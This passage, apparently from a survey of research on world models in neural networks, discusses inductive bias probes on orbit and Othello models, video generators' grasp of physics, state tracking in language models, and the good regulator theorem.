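where the square brackets count as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two different positions will share a random label half the time, so even a perfect learner gives them matching answers in half of the datasets. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

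These measures resemble the compression and distinction tests from the Manhattan study, and a model can again do well on one and badly on the other. But those tests evaluate a trained model without further training, while the inductive bias probe tests how the model learns something new.

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on corridors with two to five positions. The models did well on the shortest corridors and worse as the number of positions grew. With five positions, every model's most probable next move was valid 100% of the time, yet the scores on the probe were mixed:

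| Type of network | Respecting state, no earlier training | Respecting state, trained on moves | Distinguishing state, no earlier training | Distinguishing state, trained on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

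The transformer did worst of the five networks. The other four read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a running summary, which suits a task that requires remembering only the current position. Learning to predict moves helped all five networks respect state. But with only five labels to learn, 100 examples should be plenty for a network that has the position available.

Part of the explanation is that positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves. A network trained to predict valid moves has less reason to tell them apart than to tell them from the ends. All five networks separated these middle positions from one another less well than they separated positions with different valid moves. For Mamba, the scores were 0.76 and 0.93. (Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello.)

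For the orbits, the new tasks were simple linear functions of the planet's state. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer on 100 examples each and compared them with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state as its input. If the transformer had used the state to learn these tasks, it should have given similar answers for orbits where the oracle did. Instead, it often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

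### Five laws of gravity

By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, including its direction, and supplied the true force at 1% of the observations. The predictions for the rest were poor.

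They also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
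| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |
| True law | m₁ × m₂ / r² |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues also ran the procedure on an oracle that estimates each force from the two labelled examples with the most similar true states. The procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it.

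They conclude that the transformer uses piecemeal heuristics and extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The second part of this conclusion goes further than the evidence. According to the paper's appendix, the five samples are each 1,000 points chosen at random from the same test set. When predictions fit no simple law, a search for short formulas may well return a different one for each sample. The table shows that the predicted forces don't follow Newton's law, but one inaccurate function could have produced all five formulas.

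Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three commercial language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt described a planet orbiting a sun and listed 450 positions, with an "outcome" at 10 of them. The outcome was the strength of the gravitational force, but the prompt didn't mention this. The models had to fill in the other 440 values.

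Most of the three models' answers were poor. Their training text certainly included Newton's law of gravitation, and anyone who guessed that the outcome was a gravitational force could have calculated every missing value from one known force and the ratio of the squared distances, because the masses don't change within a system. The models therefore had trouble recognizing that a law they could state applied to an unlabelled column of numbers. However, five systems are very few, and the companies have since replaced all three models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

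### A reply: from Kepler to Newton by changing the training

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigate why the orbit transformer failed to learn Newton's law. They trace part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random when training begins. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but their lists start out as unrelated as those of any other two bins, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

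The model learned the bins' positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe on the model that Vafa and colleagues had published to recover each bin's true coordinate from the 768 numbers representing it, and got an R² of 0.86. When they used the probe to redraw a circular orbit, the orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. The force depends on the distance from the sun, which is hard to calculate from such imprecise positions.

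To see what a good map requires, they trained small networks on a simpler problem, a point that swings back and forth along a line. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the map was approximately

1 − R² = 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

If the number of bins doubles, keeping the map equally good takes about 2.2 times as much data. With 7,000 bins, adding data helped less as the total approached 100 million tokens. Cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map, but bins that wide also make predictions less precise.

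The alternative is to give the network the coordinates themselves as numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues suggest that bins helped by limiting the accumulation of errors. A network generates an orbit by using each prediction as its next input, so small errors build up, and the orbits their own network generated often ended in the sun or went off to infinity. Bins limit the problem by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, which trained the network on slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used continuous coordinates predicted better than networks that used bins, whatever the amount of training data.

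Better predictions still didn't make the network Newtonian. That depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could use. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity in the activations. One kind describes the ellipse, such as its length, width and orientation. The other describes the gravitational force. The best R² scores were approximately:

| Context length | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
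|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 positions | 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network with the long context appears to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. The one with the short context appears to compute the sun's pull at each moment, as Newton would. Networks with intermediate context lengths fell in between.

They chose a context of 2 because of the form of Newton's laws. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

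next = 2 × current − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration.

Without gravity, the planet would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, which the first two terms describe. Gravity supplies the acceleration in the last term. A network that receives only the current and previous positions can't fit an ellipse to a long path, so it needs something equivalent to the last term to predict accurately.

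The network with the long context predicted more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater resistance to noise. A researcher who picked the network with the lowest error would therefore have picked the Keplerian one. This result is evidence against the idea that a model will discover the laws of motion if it predicts motion well enough.

### Does fine-tuning measure what the model had learned?

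One objection to Vafa and colleagues is that fine-tuning changes the model. A network may contain the state and still learn a new task without using it, especially with only 100 examples. The scores also depend on how the experimenters fine-tune. In Othello, raising the number of examples from 10 to 500 lowered the transformer's score for respecting state from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its score for distinguishing state from 0.36 to 0.85.

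But Vafa and colleagues wanted to test how well the model learns new problems, because scientists who train such models mostly want to adapt them to new problems with little data. If the network represents the state but fine-tuning doesn't use that representation, it is of little use to those scientists. A low score is therefore good evidence that the model won't adapt well, but weaker evidence that it doesn't represent the state.

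In the orbit experiment, a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. The transformer therefore can't infer the planet's mass from the positions, but the oracle is given both masses in Newton's formula. This could explain some of the gap between the transformer and the oracle.

Missing information about the masses can't explain all of the poor results. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the masses from the problem, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other, and gave it two labelled points from every system it had to complete. The probe's results hardly changed, and the best formula for the predicted force was m₁ /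 e^r, still far from Newton's law.

The reply also has weaknesses. Its simulations use the same sun every time, while the star's mass varied tenfold in the original data. With a fixed sun, the pull on a planet of a given mass depends only on the planet's position, so the network could learn the pull at each place without learning how force depends on mass. If the sun's mass varies, a context of two positions isn't enough. Two positions give the planet's velocity, but the network needs a third to calculate how strongly the path is bending, and from that how heavy the sun is. So the network that Liu and colleagues call Newtonian could not have predicted the original data accurately.

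The original data also suit a Keplerian model better than a Newtonian one. Half of the sequences record positions six months apart, and in that time a planet close to its star can complete several orbits. The approximation above works only over a small fraction of an orbit. Newton's laws still hold, but using them would require simulating many small steps between observations, whereas an ellipse lets the network predict the next position directly.

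Liu and colleagues chose a context of 2 because they already knew the law. They didn't build in the inverse square, and the same restriction would suit any law in which acceleration depends only on a body's position and velocity. But scientists studying something unfamiliar wouldn't know how much of the past to hide from the model, and choosing by prediction error would have led them to the longer context.

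The two papers also measure different things. Liu and colleagues use ordinary linear probes. They don't check whether the network uses the information the probes find, which Beckmann and colleagues did for Manhattan by altering the activations. They also don't run the inductive bias probe on their improved networks, so we don't know whether the short-context network would learn a new task about forces any faster than the original did.

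The Keplerian network isn't necessarily wrong about the state either. If we know the ellipse, the planet's place on it, its direction of travel and the sun's mass, we can calculate the planet's velocity and the force on it. The two networks may therefore hold the same information in different forms. An intervention would show whether the difference matters. If a passing object knocked the planet onto a new orbit, a network that relies on the last two positions would be right again after two observations, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 would be using a mixture of positions from the old orbit and the new. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on mechanisms would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but neither paper tests this.

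### Video generators

The same question arises on a larger scale with video generators, programs such as OpenAI's Sora that make videos from a description or an opening image. They are passive predictors, trained on whatever happened to be filmed. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) set out the disagreement about them. One side argues that a model can't predict the next frame of a video without grasping how objects move and fall. The other side argues that a system that only watches can't try things out to separate causes from coincidences, and may rely on common visual patterns instead.

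Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by training video generators from scratch on simple animations. In one set, a ball moved sideways at a constant speed, and the model had to continue the video from three frames. When the ball's size and speed were within the range of the training videos, the largest model trained on the most data had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error that comes from measuring speed from pixels. When both were outside that range, the error was 0.427.

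Training on 100 times as many videos, or using a larger model, didn't reliably reduce the error outside the training range. Kang and colleagues found that the models were imitating the most similar training example. For instance, a model trained on fast balls moving in both directions might show a slow ball that then reversed direction. When training examples conflicted, the models matched colour before size, size before velocity, and velocity before shape. A model that had seen only red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball.

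The models were much better at new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues made scenes in which a red ball and four objects chosen from eight types fell and collided. Raising the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60, with ten times as many videos, cut the share of implausible results on unseen combinations from 67% to 10%. This may be enough for many practical purposes, because most everyday scenes are new arrangements of familiar objects. But a model that can't continue a ball's steady motion at an unfamiliar speed has not learned the law of inertia.

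Motamed and colleagues moved the test to real footage with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets, including a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle to interrupt the fall. Each model received either the first three seconds or a single frame and had to generate the next five seconds. The score combines how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move, and in how the result looks. Because a repeated experiment doesn't unfold in exactly the same way, they filmed each one twice and set 100% at the similarity between the two recordings.

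The best model tested in early 2025 scored 29.5%. How realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to its score, so a convincing video is poor evidence that the model has learned the physics.

A later audit found that the benchmark was partly at fault. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) judged that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear descriptions. One description put a paintbrush on a rotating platform when only the brush rotated. Fifty-nine videos, some of them among those 69, contained movement unrelated to the physics being tested, including unpredictable chance events. After they corrected these problems and changed the scoring, the ranking of six newer models shifted considerably, with Wan 2.2 falling from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last. Better descriptions helped every model except Wan 2.2, and Sora 2 gained the most, largely because it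 stopped moving the camera.

Current models still score far below the maximum on the corrected benchmark. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 40.4 for a new model, LingBot-Video, and 39.5 for Cosmos 3, its closest rival among the openly available models tested. LingBot-Video's developers ran this comparison themselves. These scores can't be compared with the 29.5% from 2025 to measure progress, because the descriptions and the scoring have both changed.

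Another problem is that a description can reveal the result. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a falling apple. If the user's text says that the apple falls, the video may show it falling for that reason alone. Rädsch and colleagues tried to avoid this by writing descriptions that included everything needed to work out the result but not the result itself.

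An overall score also doesn't show which laws a generator breaks. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, tested gravity on its own. In most models' videos, objects fell about as slowly as they would on the moon or Mars. This isn't conclusive, because a video of a fall doesn't always show the objects' size or distance, and a large, distant object appears to fall slowly. Their other test avoids this ambiguity by comparing two balls released from different heights. The balls should fall equal distances in equal times, whatever the strength of gravity, but in most models' videos they didn't.

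Thozhiyoor and colleagues then fine-tuned one of the models, a version of Wan, on just 100 examples. Objects in its videos then fell more like they do on Earth, and the higher ball moved to where it should be. Speeding up the video would have fixed the slow motion but not the unequal rates, so the model seems to have learned more than to speed up the motion. By the reasoning behind the inductive bias probe, a model that learns a rule from so few examples already had a bias towards it. The orbit transformer did not learn the force law even from thousands of solar systems, but its task was harder. It had to produce a quantity it had never predicted before, while the video model only had to improve at what it already did.

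## Do language models keep track of the state of the world inside?

Beckmann and colleagues read the Manhattan network's activations, then altered them, and found a record of the taxi's position inside the network. Both methods are best known from work on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In this debate, "world model" means a representation of the current state, such as the board position in Othello, rather than a transition function.

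In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. Every trapped disc then changes colour. A written list of moves gives only the squares, so to find a disc's colour you have to work out which later moves flipped it.

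### Reading the board from a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, so it had to learn even that B4 and C4 are neighbours.

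Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. On new games, the championship network's most probable move was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with only 0.01% for the synthetic network. To check that the network hadn't just memorised games, they trained a third on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

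They then trained probes to detect the state of the board inside the model. Each probe took the 512 numbers that one layer produced after a given move and estimated the probabilities that each square was black, white or empty. An ordinary program computed the true boards from the moves.

The simplest kind of probe is linear. For each possible answer, it multiplies the 512 numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, and the answer with the highest total wins. A non-linear probe has a layer of units in between, so it can also respond to combinations of numbers. These were the lowest error rates at any layer:

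| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control for what the probe itself learns. Even random activations contain some information about the moves, and a powerful probe might work out the board from that. If this fully explained the non-linear probe's success, the probe should have done about as well on the untrained network, but it did far worse. Training could still have put the moves into a form that made the probe's calculation easier, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the probe works out the board itself.

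The linear probes had performed poorly because of the choice of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same synthetic network to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white.

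To see why the labels matter, suppose the network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then +1 means a black disc on black's turn and a white disc on white's turn. A linear probe for colour fails because it has to give +1 the same meaning every time, but a non-linear probe can combine the number with a signal for whose turn it is. The network's code suits its task because legal moves depend on whose turn it is, and labelling discs "mine" and "yours" lets the network use the same rule for both players.

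### Changing the board and watching the moves

To find out whether the network uses the board state that the probes decode, Li and colleagues had to intervene, as the hospital did when it assigned treatment at random.

Suppose there is a white disc on E6, and Li and colleagues want the network to proceed as if it were black. They keep the probe fixed and calculate how to adjust the activations so that the probe reads black at E6 and the same as before everywhere else. They make a small adjustment and repeat:

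x' = x − α × ∂L(p(x), B') / ∂x

Here x is the list of activations, p(x) is the probe's reading of them, B' is the altered board, L measures how far the reading is from B', and α sets the size of the step. The edit uses the same measure of error as the probe's training, but adjusts the activations instead of the probe's weights.

Later layers partly undo a single edit because they also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still carry information about the original board. Li and colleagues therefore started in the middle of the network and repeated the edit at every later layer before the network made its prediction.

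For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted each missing legal move and each included illegal move as an error. Over 1,000 test cases, the network's predictions, measured against the altered board, averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized the right moves for these boards, because no game in its training data could have led to them.

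Nanda and colleagues found a much simpler edit. Each answer of a linear probe corresponds to a direction, a fixed list of 512 numbers, and they added a multiple of it to the activations:

x' = x + α × d

where d is, for example, the direction for "mine" at E6. This produced an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one.

The edit is stronger evidence than the probe because it tests whether the network's predictions depend on what the probe reads. If the probe, not the network, had computed the board, changing what the probe read would probably have had no effect on the predicted moves, or would have disrupted them at random. Instead, the network switched to the moves that were legal on the new board.

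Even so, editing the network's internal board can't show that the network relies on that board alone. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probes first got all 64 squares right with the layer where the network's top moves were first all legal. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often all legal at an earlier layer. By then fewer squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But when they edited the board late in the game, the moves still changed as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

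### A bag of heuristics

A person following a game would update the board after every move. The Othello network can't do this, because each update would need the result of the previous one from an earlier layer, and the network has only eight layers for a game of up to 60 moves. It therefore has to compute much of the board in parallel.

According to the "bag of heuristics" hypothesis, the network tracks the board using many shortcut rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, one unit in the second layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The unit doesn't apply the rule to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule can also be wrong, and when it is, the network takes more layers to arrive at the right colours. Other units respond to how many moves the players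 have made, which helps because corners and edges are more often legal moves late in the game.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules systematically. For each unit, or neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether square E2 is empty. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The others may follow rules that take more than four questions to describe, or they may take part in calculations spread across many neurons.

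To test whether the rules described what the neurons do, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that respond to one particular pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes H3 a legal move. For the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where the pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The rules are therefore fairly specific. However, even where the pattern made the move legal, the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

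This is good evidence for local rules, but weaker evidence against a representation of the board. The questions in the decision trees are about the board, and many of the neurons they describe turn a board position into legal moves. It is also unclear what a neater solution would look like in a transformer. The network has to check every square at once, so it would need a copy of any general rule for each square, and separate rules for separate squares may be close to the best it can do.

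A network built from local rules can also come close to passing the demanding tests from the Manhattan study. Those tests, which compare what a network accepts after different histories, gave opposite verdicts on the two Othello networks:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
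| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

A detour here means replacing the network's move with a random legal one. The evidence for a bag of heuristics comes from the synthetic network, which also has the nearly perfect scores. Whatever its rules are, together they make it respond almost identically to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board.

The championship network had a compression score of zero, even though a probe could read more than 90% of squares from its activations. But the score probably makes the network look worse than it is. The boards in the test came from random games, which are very different from those that experts play. Using more than the current board could also help a network predict experts' choices, since the order of the moves may reveal something about the players' plans. Li and colleagues found signs of this by editing one square at a time and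 measuring the effect on the network's predicted move. In the synthetic network, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal, while in the championship network many others mattered as well. None of this excuses the results with detours, where the championship network made illegal moves in almost every game.

### Only as much of the board as the next move needs

As with the middle positions of the corridor, different boards can allow the same legal moves, so telling them apart does little to help a network predict moves. For example, the color of a disc surrounded by others may not affect where the next player can go.

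Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The Mamba networks often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one.

This seems to conflict with probes that get 99.6% of squares right, but the two results count different things. A board has 64 squares. If errors were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy would get the whole board right only

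0.996^64 ≈ 0.77

or 77% of the time. With the 98.3% accuracy of Li and colleagues' best non-linear probe, it would be about 33%. Errors in a real game probably cluster, which would make complete boards more common than this, but a network can clearly represent nearly every square correctly and still often have something wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also used their inductive bias probe to test whether the networks merge boards that allow the same moves. After fine-tuning on random labels, the transformer scored 0.46 for telling apart boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. The other four types of network also scored lower on boards with the same legal moves. The networks may be sorting boards by their legal moves, but boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so a network that compared boards by overall resemblance would separate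 them less well too. The test covered only the first ten moves of the game.

Another of their experiments suggests that the networks retain more information than they need to predict the next move. They trained networks to determine whether black or white had more discs, which depends on every disc on the board. A transformer trained from scratch was right 75% of the time, while one first trained to predict moves was right 96% of the time. The earlier training probably would not have helped so much with counting discs if it had taught the network only which moves were legal.

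Most of these results come from small networks trained only on Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of synthetic games, each model produced an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models slower to learn the game.

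Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear transformation that would align one model's activations with another's, and found similarities of between 69% and 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a representation of the board than the earlier probes. It looks weaker to us, because the comparison didn't involve the true board. Two models trained on the same games could resemble each other because both encode the most recent moves or the stage of the game. The comparison also used versions trained on only 20,000 games. With synthetic games, those versions still chose an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time, so whatever they had in common was not accurate knowledge of the game.

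The two sides conflict less than they appear to. The synthetic network encodes nearly all of the board and uses it to choose moves, as the edits show. It can do both while computing the board with hundreds of local rules, and a network fine-tuned on a new task may still rely mostly on the features that matter for legal moves. If the hypothesis is right, though, the network has not learned Othello as a person would state it, with one rule for trapping discs that applies everywhere. A person who misunderstands that rule will make the same mistake all over the board, while a network with separate rules can be right on 59 squares and wrong on the last. Such gaps may explain the synthetic network's rare illegal moves.

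### Models trained on ordinary text

Text is a much harder test than Othello. A list of moves completely determines the board, but a story leaves most of its world unmentioned, and nobody can write down the full state to train a probe on.

Early work looked for simpler things. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, reflected how colours are related in a standard three-dimensional colour space. The best-known result is in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which reports that when Llama-2 models were given the names of places, historical figures and works of art, linear probes of their activations could estimate where the places were and when the people lived or the works appeared.

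The models had evidently learned a good deal of geography and history from text. But the location of Paris doesn't change during a story, so a model can store it as a fixed fact. Tracking a state means keeping up with changes. If Ann puts a key in a box and Bob moves the key to a drawer, the model has to connect the key with the drawer from then on.

Belinda Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a simple version of this problem in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* They trained or fine-tuned language models to give the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. Some models learned to combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Eight swaps can then be combined in three rounds instead of eight updates, which gets around the limit on layers that the Othello network also faces.

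Other models first used a heuristic to rule out half of the answers, then combined swaps to choose among the rest. With three objects, three of the six possible orders can occur only after an even number of swaps, and the other three only after an odd number. The models that didn't use the heuristic tended to learn faster and handle longer series better. The experiment shows what a transformer can learn when it is trained on this task, but a chatbot reading a story may not work the same way.

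In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They asked the model what one character believes a container holds, then swapped activations between stories to see which changed the answer. The model appears to label each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, then use the labels of the character and container in the question to find the right drink.

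On this account, the model stores labelled pieces of information and retrieves the one it needs to answer a question, rather than updating a complete description of the scene after every sentence. This can give the same answers as a complete record would, but it depends on the labels staying distinct.

Language models don't always keep track of the state of the world. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on lists of facts such as who loves which food. Looking up a fact by its position worked well in short lists but became unreliable in the middle of longer ones. The models partly compensated with two other methods, one that uses the paired word ("pie" to find Ann) and one that points directly to the answer. As in Othello, several mechanisms contribute to the same prediction, and their reliability depends on the situation. A model that keeps two characters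 apart when a story has only those two may still confuse them when it has twenty.

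## Must an agent that plans well have a correct world model?

The studies of Othello and Manhattan searched trained networks for world models. We can also start from what an agent achieves and ask whether it could have done that without a world model. If it couldn't, its success would prove that it has one, without the need for a probe.

The roboticist Brooks, whose slogan was that the world is its own best model, thought that much intelligent behaviour needs no model. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he described robots he built in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. None of the layers planned a route on a map. Critics thought Brooks was rejecting all internal representation, but he denied this. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*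 quotes his later reply that such a robot can have "representations which are partial models of the world".

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that a successful and efficient regulator has to model what it regulates. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady while conditions change, such as an airport's control tower or the part of a cow's brain that controls its temperature. Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must model its environment. Their paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

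We can follow the proof with a heating system. Let S be the weather (cold, mild or hot), R the system's action (heat, do nothing or cool) and Z the temperature indoors. Each combination of weather and action produces one temperature. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) × log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of temperature z. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the temperature is always the same. (It doesn't matter which temperature. A system that keeps the house at 40°C every day does as well on this measure as one that keeps it at 20°C.)

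Suppose that on cold days the regulator sometimes heats and sometimes does nothing, and the two actions produce different temperatures. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose temperature is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that produce different temperatures in the same weather. It may mix actions that produce the same temperature, but using only one of them would give the same result, so the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one action for each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby write this as a mapping h from S to R, and count a regulator that has such a mapping as a model of the system.

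Most of the criticism concerns that last step. "Heat when cold, do nothing when mild, cool when hot" is a policy. It doesn't predict what would happen if the system cooled the house on a cold day, as a world model would have to. Richens and colleagues point out that the mapping can even be constant. A deep cellar might stay at 12°C in all weather if left alone, so its best regulator does nothing every day. By the theorem's definition, doing nothing is then a model of the weather. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that a definition this permissive provides no evidence that agents need models. On Thobani's account, a model has to make predictions that represent variables in the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

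Wentworth (2021) points out another problem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*: the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state. A heating system that receives the word "cold" doesn't have to work out the weather. The proof still holds if the heating system has only indirect data, such as readings from a sensor on the roof, as long as the data determine the weather. But it then shows only that the simplest optimal regulator behaves like one that works out the weather and then chooses an action. The regulator might choose its action directly from the readings.

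The title of Conant and Ashby's paper also overstates the result. They acknowledge that a regulator can be optimal without being a model, though they call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". The theorem therefore covers only some good regulators, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*.

### Two attempts to repair it

Wentworth offers a stronger theorem, which we can illustrate with two doctors. A night doctor examines a patient and leaves a note for the morning doctor, who will have to make a decision that the night doctor can't foresee, such as whether to operate or whether to isolate the patient. The note should be as short as possible, but it has to distinguish between any two sets of findings that could call for different decisions. If the range of possible decisions is wide enough, the shortest adequate note contains exactly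 the probability of each illness given the findings.

The theorem assumes that the regulator decides optimally, receives information in at least two stages, stores as little as it can in between, and may face enough different problems later. Such a regulator must contain a model in a much stronger sense than Conant and Ashby's. However, the model covers only the current state, so the note records what is probably wrong with the patient but not what an operation would do.

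Virgo and colleagues keep the claim that every good regulator has a model but change what it means to have one. In their theorem, an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. For example, suppose a thermostat switches off at 21°C and on at 19°C, and the room warms by one degree a minute while the thermostat is on and cools at the same rate while it is off. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is 20 or 21. If the thermostat is on, then after a minute of warming the temperature consistent with its belief is 20 or 21. A sensor reading of 21 rules out 20, and the thermostat switches to "off", the state whose belief includes 21.

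The observer chooses this interpretation of the thermostat, and others are possible. An interpretation can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which works but has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. They therefore reject the advice Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, that designers of regulators should start by building a model.

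### Agents that can achieve many goals

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to agents that can achieve a wide range of goals, not just one. It uses "model" in the stronger sense of an approximate transition function, which describes roughly what each action does in each state. They prove that such an agent's choices contain enough information to work out this function, within an error that they calculate.

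The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and always see which state it is in. The slippery corridor from the beginning meets these conditions if the lights are on.

The simplest goal is to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also require certain actions, and they can form sequences, such as reaching position 1, then position 5, then position 3. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth, n. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

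The agent may fall short of the best possible agent, but only by an amount set by its failure rate, δ. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 45% of the time.

Let P be the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate that one can recover from the agent's choices. The theorem guarantees that

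|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

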